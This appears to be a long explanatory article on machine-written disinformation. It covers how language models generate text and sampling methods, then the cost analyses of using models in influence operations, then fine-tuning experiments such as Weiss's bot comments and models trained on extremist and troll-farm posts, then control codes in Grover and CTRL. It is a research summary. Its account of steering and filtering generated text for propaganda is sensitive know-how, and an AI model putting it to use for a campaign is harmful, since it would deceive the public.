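# Machine-written disinformation and controllable text generation

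## What is machine-written disinformation, and how does a language model write a news story?

Machine-written disinformation is false or misleading text that a computer program composes and people spread to deceive. The programs are language models, statistical models that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a sentence or an article. Public concern about them dates largely from February 2019, when OpenAI, a research group in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a model that could turn a two-sentence opening into a complete, invented news story. It is uncertain whether such models can write a convincing false story, and whether they can write the particular story a campaign wants. Research on controllable generation, which studies methods for producing text with a property the user has chosen, is relevant to the second question.

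### Disinformation and the campaigns that spread it

The European Commission's *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent. If a seller makes up a cold remedy and advertises it, he spreads disinformation, but a man who believes the advertisement and forwards it spreads misinformation. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the text alone is not enough to tell them apart. The same is true of a language model's output, because a program has no intention to deceive. A false article on a researcher's disk becomes misinformation or disinformation only when a person does something with it.

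An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. It need not rely on falsehoods, since carefully chosen true stories can also influence people. Its narrative is the message its texts convey. For example, a restaurant chain might secretly pay for hundreds of online reviews conveying the narrative that the independent restaurants in town are dirty, each in different words and with a different meal and complaint. Some officials now prefer to define the problem by the actors' conduct rather than by content. EU DisinfoLab's *Countering disinformation* describes one such definition, a newer term from the European Union's diplomatic service for manipulation by states.

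Writing is only one part of a disinformation campaign. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides a campaign into stages. Operators study the audience they want to manipulate, then set up accounts and personas to address it. They produce content, post it, and amplify it with bots and the platforms' own algorithms. They engage real users directly, which CSET classes as trolling, and finally try to change minds or prompt public action. A language model helps with the content stage and, to some extent, the trolling, since replies are text too. It does not supply a believable account or an audience. Andrew Lohn of CSET, who helped to test GPT-2's successor GPT-3 on disinformation tasks, said that much of the labour in "troll factories", offices that post propaganda under false identities, goes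 into creating fake accounts and spreading the material. Lohn added that a model might reduce their need for writers who speak the target country's language and know its politics.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 and its successors are autoregressive language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They built its tokens by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rare ones are split into several. The resulting vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can represent any string of characters.

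The model's task is to assign a probability to a text x, a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The number of possible texts is far too large to list, so the model breaks the problem up with the chain rule of probability:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x₍<ᵢ₎ stands for all the tokens before the i-th, and the vertical bar means "given". As an example with invented numbers, suppose each word in "The soup was cold" is one token. If the probability is 0.05 for "The" at the start of a text, 0.001 for "soup" after "The", 0.2 for "was" after "The soup", and 0.3 for "cold" after "The soup was", then the whole sentence has probability 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.3, or three in a million. The rule is exact for any sequence and requires no assumptions about language. The only difficulty is estimating the individual factors, which a neural network does.

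Pre-training, the first and general round of training, needs no human labels, because every document contains its own answers. As Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page explains, the target is simply the input shifted by one token, and a mask keeps the network from using any token that comes later. At each position the network gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The total penalty is the loss:

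L = −∑ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

summed over every position in every training document. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.3, that position adds about 1.2 to the loss (using natural logarithms). A probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. The training program then nudges the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss, and does so over and over across the whole collection. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which measures how unlikely the model finds a text.

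A language model generates text by continuing a prompt supplied by the user. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. It repeats this until it picks a special end-of-document token or reaches a length limit. GPT-2 does not outline the text first and cannot change earlier tokens, so an early oddity becomes part of the context for everything after it. The context is limited to 1,024 tokens, which is a few pages at most.

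### How the program picks a token

Language models do badly at open-ended writing when they always take the most probable next token, or when they search for the most probable continuation as a whole. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a mid-sized version of GPT-2 an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which keeps several high-probability continuations and extends them in parallel, the output soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They found that each time a phrase is repeated, the model gives a higher probability to repeating it again.

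The alternative is sampling, which chooses the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Without any adjustment, sampling has the opposite problem, and the text becomes incoherent. The same opening led to a passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor with a nonsense name. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to what they call the unreliable tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together have a substantial share of the probability. If the tail gets 1 per cent of the probability at every step, a passage of 200 tokens has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one token from it, and the model must then continue from that token.

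Three adjustments are in common use. Temperature divides every score uᵢ by a number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / ∑ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature T below 1 exaggerates the differences between token probabilities and makes the output more predictable, while a T above 1 reduces those differences. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, then rescales the same way.

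Suppose that a restaurant review has reached "The soup was", and that only five tokens can follow.

| Next token | Unadjusted (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| salty | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| fine | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

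Low temperature makes "purple" rare without ruling it out. Top-k with k = 2 removes it, along with two good words. It takes three tokens to reach the nucleus threshold of 0.8 (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85), so the nucleus keeps "salty". The two cut-offs differ more after "a glass of red", and no single k suits both contexts. The token "wine" might have a probability of 0.96 there, so the nucleus contains only that word. Top-k still keeps the runner-up, even if it makes no sense, and rescaling makes it slightly more likely than before.

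Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and compared their perplexity with that of human writing. Unadjusted sampling produced text less probable than human writing. Beam search and top-k produced text more probable than human writing, a sign of too little variety. Nucleus sampling came closest to the perplexity of human writing.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical explanation of why cut-offs help. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero "true probability", meaning that it could occur in that position in real language. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the resulting sentence is accurate.

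### GPT-2 and its news stories

Radford and colleagues trained four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. OpenAI released the models in stages, starting with the smallest. All four are Transformers, neural networks that can use information from any earlier position in a text when predicting what comes next.

The team wanted training data that was broader than a news archive and cleaner than a raw crawl of the web. It collected the pages behind every outbound link on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's approval points. This gave 45 million links. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, the team had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, none from links later than December 2017, and named the collection WebText. Karma was a rough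 sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny, but it did not measure accuracy. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined an open replica of WebText, whose documents often came from news websites, and checked those sites against ratings of factual reliability. Some of the sites were unreliable, and their pages had a much higher proportion of toxic content.

The sample that made GPT-2 famous continues the unicorn opening. Radford and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40 and published the best of ten attempts. The story names the animals Ovid's Unicorn and introduces Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist at the University of La Paz, who leads companions into a valley. His quotations appear where a reporter would place them. The story also contradicts itself, giving the unicorns four horns and describing a mystery of almost two centuries about previously unknown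 animals.

A second sample looked more like something a propagandist might use. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) reprinted it in full. People at OpenAI wrote two sentences about the theft of a train carriage carrying nuclear material in Cincinnati, and the model wrote the rest. Its article cites an email to Ohio news outlets, names the federal agencies that would plausibly take part in a search, quotes the Energy Secretary on the danger to public health, and reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not immediately released any information. But it calls the Energy Secretary "Tom Hicks", when Rick Perry held the office at the time, and it places Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati.

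OpenAI hand-picked these samples, as it acknowledged in its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It also reported failures such as repetition, abrupt changes of topic and fires that burn under water. It judged about half of the outputs reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do poorly on technical or obscure subjects. Even so, the model was a large advance on earlier systems. Older programs that stored statistics about word sequences tended to write ungrammatical, incoherent text that any reader could spot.

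### Why the form comes without the facts

One of the less flattering samples in the GPT-2 paper best shows what a language model learns from training. Radford and colleagues gave the smallest model a passage about soldiers in the American Civil War. The model continued with two paragraphs of a corporal's biography, produced the marker that ends a document, and began a new one with a Moscow dateline, a July date and the name of the Reuters news agency. The garbled report that followed linked the Syrian opposition to Donald Trump's border wall and included a photo caption. The prompt had not asked for news, but the model had finished one document, and new documents often start as agency reports.

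The loss function explains why a language model learns the form of a news story more easily than its facts. A dateline has nearly the same shape in every agency report, and a closing quotation mark very often precedes "said", a name and a title. These patterns recur in a great many documents, so a model lowers its loss a good deal by reproducing them. Which person held an office in a given month depends on facts that may appear in only a few documents, and a wrong name of the right kind fits the pattern as well as the correct one. Training compares the model's prediction only with the token in the document, so if the document is false, the model lowers its loss by predicting the falsehood. During generation there is no document to compare with. OpenAI says in its documentation, which Hugging Face quotes, that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

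Facts help to predict text, so a language model learns some of them in training. Radford and colleagues tested this with short factual questions. GPT-2 answered 4.1 per cent of them correctly, while the smallest model they tested did no better than the 1.0 per cent that a program can reach by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. On the 1 per cent of questions where GPT-2 assigned its answers the highest probability, it was right 63.1 per cent of the time. Asked which US state has the largest land mass, it answered California, with a probability of 59 per cent. Asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it answered Janet Yellen, who had held that post herself. Both answers are wrong but of the right kind, a state and a well-known name from central banking. Today's models are much larger, have had further training and get far more such questions right, but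 their pre-training is still based on predicting tokens.

Sampling adds errors even where the model has learned the fact. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used the question "What is the capital of Australia?" in *CTRL*, a paper from the software company Salesforce about a model built for controllable generation. A well-trained model gives the highest probability to Canberra and smaller probabilities to Sydney, Melbourne and other Australian cities, so sampling will sometimes return Sydney. If Canberra had a probability of 0.9, one answer in ten would be wrong, and an article with ten such facts would get all of them right only about a third of the time. Cutting off the tail gives little protection, since Sydney is a sensible word there and may well survive the cut. Always taking the top token would give Canberra but would also cause the repetition described earlier. Keskar and colleagues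 proposed a compromise that stays close to the top token but lowers the scores of tokens already used. They noted that it works only if the model's probabilities are reliable to begin with.

A wrong capital city in a generated text is unhelpful to readers who want the truth, but it is also of little use to someone who wants to deceive them, because it is a random error that supports no narrative. The same randomness affects a text's topic and slant. Radford and colleagues printed six continuations of one blog post about a mint chocolate cake. One lists the ingredients for meringue cookies, another recalls two failures on Christmas morning, and a third describes a card with kittens on it. All six sound like a baking blog, but a company that wanted the post to recommend its brand of peppermint extract could not have used any of them.

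The prompt gives the user some influence. OpenAI described GPT-2 as "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it continues, and the nuclear-theft story stayed on its subject. But Keskar and colleagues considered a prompt only a rough guide or starting point. In *Detecting computer-generated disinformation* (2021), Stiff and Johansson of the Swedish Defence Research Agency judged that prompts, and even further training on chosen texts, generally give too little control for an information operation. They knew of no state that had yet used language models in one, and suggested this might be because, until recently, it had been complicated to hold a model to a specific narrative while keeping its output varied and well written.

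In the notation above, GPT-2 samples from p(x | prompt), the distribution of texts that could plausibly follow a given opening. People running a disinformation campaign want samples from p(x | prompt, a), where a is an attribute such as a topic, sentiment or stance. A model can write fluently on almost any subject without giving its user a dependable way to get text with a chosen attribute.

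## Why is uncontrolled text of little use to a targeted campaign?

A targeted campaign can use only texts that meet specific requirements. The restaurant chain that secretly pays for reviews needs every review to complain about independent restaurants in the right town, since a scathing review of the chain itself would do harm. Each review should sound like an annoyed diner and use the town's language and idiom. It also has to fit the other reviews. A reviewer who claimed to be vegetarian in May can't complain about an undercooked steak in June, and two accounts can't tell the same story in the same words.

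A targeted campaign needs text that meets its requirements for topic, stance, target, tone, language and consistency, and a text that fails one of them may be worse than no text. Lapses in language and consistency have helped to expose real operations. Musser (2023), in the CSET paper *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, mentions stilted phrasing by non-native speakers, foreign idioms that make no sense in the target language, and "copypasta", the same passage pasted into many posts.

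### What a prompted GPT-2 gets wrong

The most common problem is that the text drifts off topic. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) gave the second-smallest version of GPT-2 the opening "The chicken". The model wrote that the chicken was now out on the grill, then moved on to a proposed property development in Portland's West End. Both sentences are fluent. Web pages often put unrelated items one after another, so a change of subject can be a fairly probable continuation.

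Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, measured drift along with nine other kinds of problem. They trained crowd workers to mark faults in about 1,300 paragraphs of news text, without telling them which were written by journalists and which by language models. A passage counted as "off-prompt" if it was unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicted it. In one example, the opening is about dogs being the new kids, and the continuation is about how scary it can be to visit the dentist. GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, wrote less incoherent text and made fewer common-sense errors. But with the same sampling settings, off-prompt errors did not fall any further from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

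Some of the drift comes from choosing tokens at random. When Dou and colleagues made GPT-3 always choose the most probable token, with a penalty on tokens it had already used, its paragraphs had about as few errors overall as the journalists'. But this setting removes most of the variety that a campaign needs to produce hundreds of different reviews.

A second problem is that the model invents details, which can undermine the user's message. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which GPT-2 continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. One reader complained that the story made no sense because it had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars and a North Korean tanker seizing American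 shipping lanes. This reversed the ship's role in the seizure, so a propagandist who wanted to blame one particular side could not have published the story.

Uncontrolled text can stay on topic and still take the wrong side. If a review opens with "People had told me the kitchen was filthy", a language model could continue with "and they were right" or "but I have never eaten better", because the opening sets the topic but not the verdict. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, concluded in late 2019 that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from a language model without considerable human oversight.

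### Generating and discarding

Oversight can be as simple as generating many drafts and throwing most of them away. Let p be the usable share, the fraction of drafts that a campaign could publish as they are. If the drafts are independent of one another, the probability that the first usable one is draft number k is

(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · p

and the average of k under this distribution is 1/p. A usable share of one half means two drafts per text on average, and a share of one tenth means ten.

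The experiments by Dathathri and colleagues give a rough idea of p for a model without steering. They chose seven topics, among them science, religion and the military, and generated 420 texts from 20 short openings such as "The issue focused". Human judges found that 11.1 per cent of the unsteered texts were on the intended topic. In a separate test with 90 texts, half meant to be positive and half negative, 19.3 per cent had the intended sentiment. If topic and sentiment were independent, the share with both would be

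0.111 × 0.193 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 per cent, which means some 47 drafts for each text. Luck varies, too. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, the operator would need about 140 drafts.

The estimate of 47 drafts is an illustration, not a measurement. It treats topic and sentiment as independent, but texts about war, for example, are seldom cheerful. More importantly, the openings gave no hint of the intended topic, so 11.1 per cent is the rate at which GPT-2 produced that topic by chance. An operator who mentioned restaurants in the prompt would get restaurants far more often. The sentiment figure also depends on the judge. A classifier trained on film reviews put it at 52.2 per cent, which lowers the estimate to about 17 drafts.

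Even with a better prompt, each added requirement reduces the share of usable drafts. If a model met each of the six requirements in 70 per cent of its drafts, independently, only 0.7⁶ or about 12 per cent of the drafts would meet them all. Longer texts are also more likely to fail. If each sentence independently had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, 59 per cent of five-sentence reviews would have no faulty sentences, but only 4 per cent of thirty-sentence articles would.

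### What a usable text costs

Computer time for 47 drafts may cost very little. The expensive part is that somebody has to read them. The cost of a usable text is

(generation + review) / p

where both costs are per draft. The machine saves money only when this comes to less than the cost of having a person write the text. Take a worker who needs five minutes to write a review by hand and one minute to check a generated one, and treat generation as free. The machine then pays only if 1/p is less than 5, that is, if the usable share is above 20 per cent.

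| Usable share | Average minutes of checking per usable text | Compared with five minutes of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 47 | more than nine times as long |
| 10% | 10 | twice as long |
| 20% | 5 | the same |
| 50% | 2 | 60% less |
| 75% | 1.3 | 73% less |

Experts disagreed about which end of this scale was realistic. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI, Stanford University and others held in October 2020. One participant doubted that the danger was large, since photography and Photoshop had caused similar alarm. Another view was that human labour might still be the more cost-effective way to produce disinformation, but other participants thought automation much cheaper than training and paying people. The participants agreed that someone should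 study the economics.

Musser took up that question and quoted the workshop as a motive. The model in the 2023 paper has the same shape as the formula above. Let w be a propagandist's hourly wage and L the number of posts that the propagandist can write in an hour, so that a handwritten post costs w/L. With a language model, the same person prompts and reviews α times as fast as he or she writes, and each draft adds a computing cost IC. The machine is cheaper when

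(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

Since computing costs are usually small compared with wages, this condition simplifies to roughly p > 1/α. In the restaurant example α is 5, which gives the 20 per cent threshold.

Few propagandists publish their financial records, so Musser estimated the inputs from press reports on Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" in St Petersburg. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Output ranged from about 5 posts an hour for people running Twitter accounts to 25 for people leaving comments. Musser varied α from 2 to 10, drew 10,000 random combinations of the inputs and calculated the result for each.

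A human-written post cost 44 cents on average. The language model broke even, on average, when about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51. If three quarters of its drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two thirds of its writing costs, though the interval around that saving runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. In the data that Twitter released on state-linked campaigns between 2018 and 2021, Musser counted only three countries with more than 10 million posts.

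The break-even figure is less certain than it looks. Nearly all its uncertainty comes from α, and the values for α come from studies of programmers using code-completion tools, which may be a poor guide to how quickly someone can check a political post. The paper's definition of "usable" also includes drafts that need a light edit. A reviewer who edits more will rescue more drafts but get through fewer in an hour, so there is a trade-off between α and p. Since p depends on the task as well as the model, a model that saves money on tweets might lose money on news articles.

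Still, the calculation does much to settle the workshop dispute, because both sides could be right about different values of p. Human writers are cheaper than the model when the usable share of its output is a few per cent, and much more expensive when it is 75 per cent. But the calculation covers only the cost of writing, and Musser points out that fake accounts often cost more.

If reading is the main expense, a program could do some of the reading. Stiff and Johansson describe an early system in which a separate classifier discarded every generated text with the wrong sentiment. They note that the model may have to write a great deal before it produces something suitable. Another drawback is that when usable drafts are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can pass more bad drafts than good ones. Suppose that 20 drafts in 1,000 are usable, and that a filter passes 90 per cent of the usable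 drafts and 10 per cent of the others. The reviewer receives 18 good drafts and 98 bad ones. The usable share has risen from 2 to about 16 per cent, but in the restaurant example it is still cheaper to write by hand.

Dathathri and colleagues generated several unsteered drafts at a time and let a classifier or word list choose the best. This raised the share of texts with the right sentiment from 19.3 to 41.5 per cent, but the share on the right topic rose only from 11.1 to 15.8 per cent. They explain the difference by how often GPT-2 produces each attribute without steering. Negative sentences turn up fairly often, so a handful of drafts will probably contain one, but there may be no draft about space exploration for the filter to select.

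### Campaigns that only want noise

Some campaigns may not care what their texts say, and uncontrolled text could still be useful to them. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain describe a tactic of producing so much media noise that citizens stop listening, and they warn that GPT-2 could turn the volume of that noise "way up". Musser concedes that an operator can drop the human reviewer if the aim is distraction and the quality of individual posts doesn't matter.

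When a campaign needs only noise, almost any fluent text is usable, so in the cost model p is close to 1 and review costs nothing. The only remaining cost is computing, which Musser put at between 0.06 and 2.4 cents a post. The cheapest human post in the same model costs 6 cents, so machine-written noise is always cheaper, even with no steering.

I find fewer examples of pure noise than the argument needs.

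Most mass-comment campaigns promote one side of an issue. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that 96 per cent of them showed signs of search-and-replace software, and that about 17 million of the 22 million favoured repeal. The software worked from templates, in which a sentence with eight slots and three interchangeable phrases for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, all with the same message.

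A template gives its author complete control over stance but almost no variety, and analysts later picked out the fake comments by their shared structure. Unsteered GPT-2 would have produced many varied comments, but some would have supported each side of the question and others neither. That mix is acceptable to an operator who wants people to give up on the news, but not to one who wants to make a policy look popular.

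### Fine-tuning, the coarse remedy

The first widely used way to shift a model's output was fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It uses the same procedure and loss as pre-training and changes only the documents. As the parameters adjust, the model's distribution p(x) moves towards the distribution of the new texts, and prompts that once led to many kinds of document now lead mostly to one kind. OpenAI suggested the idea when it announced GPT-2, using Amazon reviews as the example.

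Max Weiss, then an undergraduate, gave the clearest demonstration in 2019. He had seen how much effort advocacy groups put into collecting public comments. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), that he wanted federal agencies to understand what their policies might lead to. His test case was Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

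Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments submitted on similar proposals in 17 other states. He replaced the names of states, cities and governors with their Idaho equivalents, cleaned and split the comments, and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the result. It produced 179,034 distinct comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 (48 per cent) that he judged highly coherent and relevant. A program submitted these to the government's website over four days in October 2019, and they made up 55.3 per cent of all the comments the proposal received. Weiss then told the agency which ones were his and withdrew them. In a survey, 108 people who had passed a screening test did no better than chance at telling a sample of his comments from the others, and were right 49.63 per cent of the time.

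A usable share of 48 per cent is impressive for the weakest model in the family and well above Musser's break-even point, but Weiss had made the task easier in two ways. First, he kept the comments short, because longer ones are more likely to contain mistakes that reveal a machine wrote them. Even then, one comment he submitted contradicted itself by having a woman lose her job a week after her termination. Second, he did not select for stance. The model had learned the mixture of opinions in its training data, so the largest group of comments opposed the proposal, while a substantial number supported it or took no side. A real lobby would have had to discard the comments that did not support its position. If, to take an invented figure, 60 per cent of the coherent comments had supported it, the usable share would have been 29 per cent, barely enough to save money.

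Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tried to control the ideology of generated text. In work that Solaiman and colleagues published as an appendix, the researchers fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on writings from one extremist ideology: right-wing extremism, Islamism, anarchism or Marxism-Leninism. They generated about 50 long texts from each copy, all from the same neutral opening. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and when a program sorted the texts by topic, the four ideologies formed clear clusters.

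However, a text can use a group's vocabulary without taking its side. One text from the right-wing copy called for several lines for the destruction of Christianity before it returned to attacking Islam. The researchers traced the lapse to a manifesto in the training data whose author sets out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. The model had learned that such arguments occur in this kind of document, but it had no separate representation of the document's side that a user could set. Word counts and topic clusters would hardly register this lapse, since the text uses the right words throughout. The researchers found only a few such inconsistencies, but they found them by reading, which is the work that fine-tuning was supposed to reduce.

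Tone was also fixed. Two of the Middlebury researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), looked back on the experiment a year later in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They recall that a model trained on manifestos took 10 to 12 hours to fine-tune on a modest rented machine, and afterwards everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. It could not easily be switched to another ideology either. They found GPT-3 far more flexible, because a few examples in the prompt could replace the training.

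To generate social media posts, an operator would need a model trained on posts. Rahman, Tully and Foster, in *Attention is All They Need*, built one at the security company FireEye to help analysts recognise influence operations. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 wrote in the fairly formal style of web articles. After fine-tuning on posts from Internet Research Agency accounts, it wrote short, indignant messages that ended with hashtags and emojis. They also fine-tuned a separate model on each of three collections of the agency's tweets and tested each model on all three. Every model predicted unseen posts from its own collection best, although the same organisation had produced all three.

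By 2023 the computing was cheap. In one of Musser's scenarios, a propagandist fine-tunes a freely downloadable model for $600, whereas training a large model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only beyond about 410 million posts. Text to train on was harder to get. Weiss had his 18,896 comments because thousands of people had already argued about Medicaid in other states, and FireEye had millions of tweets because paid trolls had spent years writing them. A new narrative has no such archive. To fine-tune a model on the claim that the independent restaurants in one town are dirty, the chain would first have to write or collect many reviews making that claim, then repeat the work to praise its own desserts.

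## How do control codes steer a model that was trained to obey them?

A single language model can learn to write both hostile and flattering restaurant reviews if every review in its training data begins with a label that shows which kind it is. The label is called a control code, and it can mark properties such as a star rating or a source. After training, a user types the label to get a new text with that property. Two models from 2019 made the idea well known. Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, wrote news articles to users' specifications, and Salesforce's CTRL had codes for dozens of kinds of text.

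### From p(x) to p(x | c)

GPT-2 learned p(x), the probability of a text x among all the texts in its training data. A conditional language model learns p(x | c), the probability of x among the texts that carry the code c. Keskar and colleagues add the code to each factor of the chain rule:

p(x | c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, c)

The loss changes in the same way:

L = −∑ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, c)

The training program puts the control code in front of the text, and the network processes it like any other earlier token. The network needs no new parts, and training is otherwise unchanged.

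The network comes to depend on the control code because the code helps it predict the text, though nothing in the loss requires it to follow the code. Suppose that half the reviews in a collection have one star and half have five, and that only "cold" or "delicious" ever follows "The soup was". In one-star reviews the word is "cold" nine times in ten, and in five-star reviews it is "delicious" nine times in ten. Without a code for the star rating, the network's best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 at that position. With the code, it can give the likelier word a probability of 0.9, and the average loss falls to 0.33. Training moves the parameters towards a lower loss, so after thousands of reviews the code strongly affects the prediction. If the codes were assigned at random, they would not lower the loss, and the network would learn to ignore them.

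A model without labels samples from a mixture of all these distributions:

p(x) = ∑ p(c) · p(x | c)

where the sum runs over the codes. Weiss's fine-tuned GPT-2 had this problem when it wrote comments for and against Idaho's Medicaid proposal. If each training comment had carried a label for its stance, Weiss could have asked for one side only.

The label can be meaningless in itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with each web page's site name placed before its text. The model needed a third less data to reach the same average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. The benefit was just as large when they replaced each site name with a random string, so for this purpose the label only had to show which texts came from the same site.

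Readable labels are more useful for steering because a user can make up new ones from familiar parts. When Gao and colleagues invented a web address to suit each test, such as one for a non-existent quiz site, their model's average score rose slightly. Putting Wikipedia's name in front of the prompt made toxic output several times less likely.

### Grover writes news from chosen fields

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover to act as an attacker. They took this approach from computer security, where defenders try to work out what an opponent could do before designing a defence. The adversary tries to produce stories that seem real to readers and match chosen attributes, such as being persuasive. The verifier must tell those stories from real news. It can learn from unlimited real articles but few of the adversary's, because platforms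 get such examples only when they block an account or a website.

To study this contest before machine-written propaganda became common, the team needed the kind of text generator an adversary would use. They considered GPT-2 too hard to control with a prompt. A prompt would also leave a human-written passage at the top of every article, which could distort a study of detection.

News articles come with labels of their own. Grover treats an article as five fields and models them together:

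p(outlet, date, authors, headline, body)

Special tokens mark where each field starts and ends. The user fills in any of the fields, and the program arranges them in the order above. The program then adds the opening token for the field the user wants and samples until the model produces the closing token.

One of the paper's examples starts with three fields: the technology site TechCrunch, a date in May 2019, and a headline saying that Rowan Zellers's new startup had raised 17 million for an "Uber for Dogs". Grover first wrote the body, which called the company DogSpotter, gave it an Australian owner and a list of investors, and quoted Zellers as its chief executive. Grover then wrote a new headline to suit the body: "DogSpotter raises $17M to improve your search for walking services". The new headline uses the company name that Grover had invented in the body. Grover can fill in a missing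 byline in the same way.

An ordinary left-to-right model could not have written that second headline, because the headline comes before the body in the standard order. Training on every order of the five fields would mean 5! = 120 arrangements. Zellers and colleagues instead divided each training article's fields at random into two groups, kept the standard order within each group, and trained the model to predict one group after the other. This leaves at most 2⁵ = 32 arrangements to learn. They also removed individual fields 10 per cent of the time, and everything except the body 35 per cent of the time, so that Grover would work with incomplete information.

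The largest Grover has 1.5 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-2. It was trained on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. On articles published after the training data ended, its perplexity on the body was 8.7 when it had the other four fields. Across the three sizes of Grover, those fields lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9. Because perplexity is an average per token, a small drop makes a whole article much more probable. If it falls from 9.3 to 8.7, a 500-token article becomes (9.3/8.7)⁵⁰⁰, or about 300 trillion, times as probable.

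Grover's articles mostly matched their headlines. Readers had trusted its rewritten propaganda more than the originals, so the team tested whether the model had ignored the headlines it was given. Raters scored how well each body matched its headline on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 meant "somewhat related" but slightly off. Human-written propaganda averaged 2.85 and Grover's averaged 2.64.

However, an article may not match its attributes throughout. Given a headline that called *The Last Sharknado* a gem of an action movie, Grover wrote a generally favourable review that praised the "bizarrely funny" dialogue. But the review also mentioned "many disappointments", and it first implied that the Russo brothers had directed the film, then credited someone else.

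### CTRL takes its codes from the source of each text

Grover writes only news. CTRL, which has 1.63 billion parameters, learned from 140 gigabytes of much more varied text, including Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, Amazon reviews, news and posts from 45 Reddit forums. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* reports more than 50 control codes.

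Keskar and colleagues took the codes from information that already came with the data, so no one had to read the texts to label them. Amazon reviews received the code "Reviews", and posts from a legal advice forum received "Legal". The training program cut the data into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the front of each one, so even a passage from the middle of a novel began with "Books". Secondary codes, such as a review's star rating, appeared only where the data contained them.

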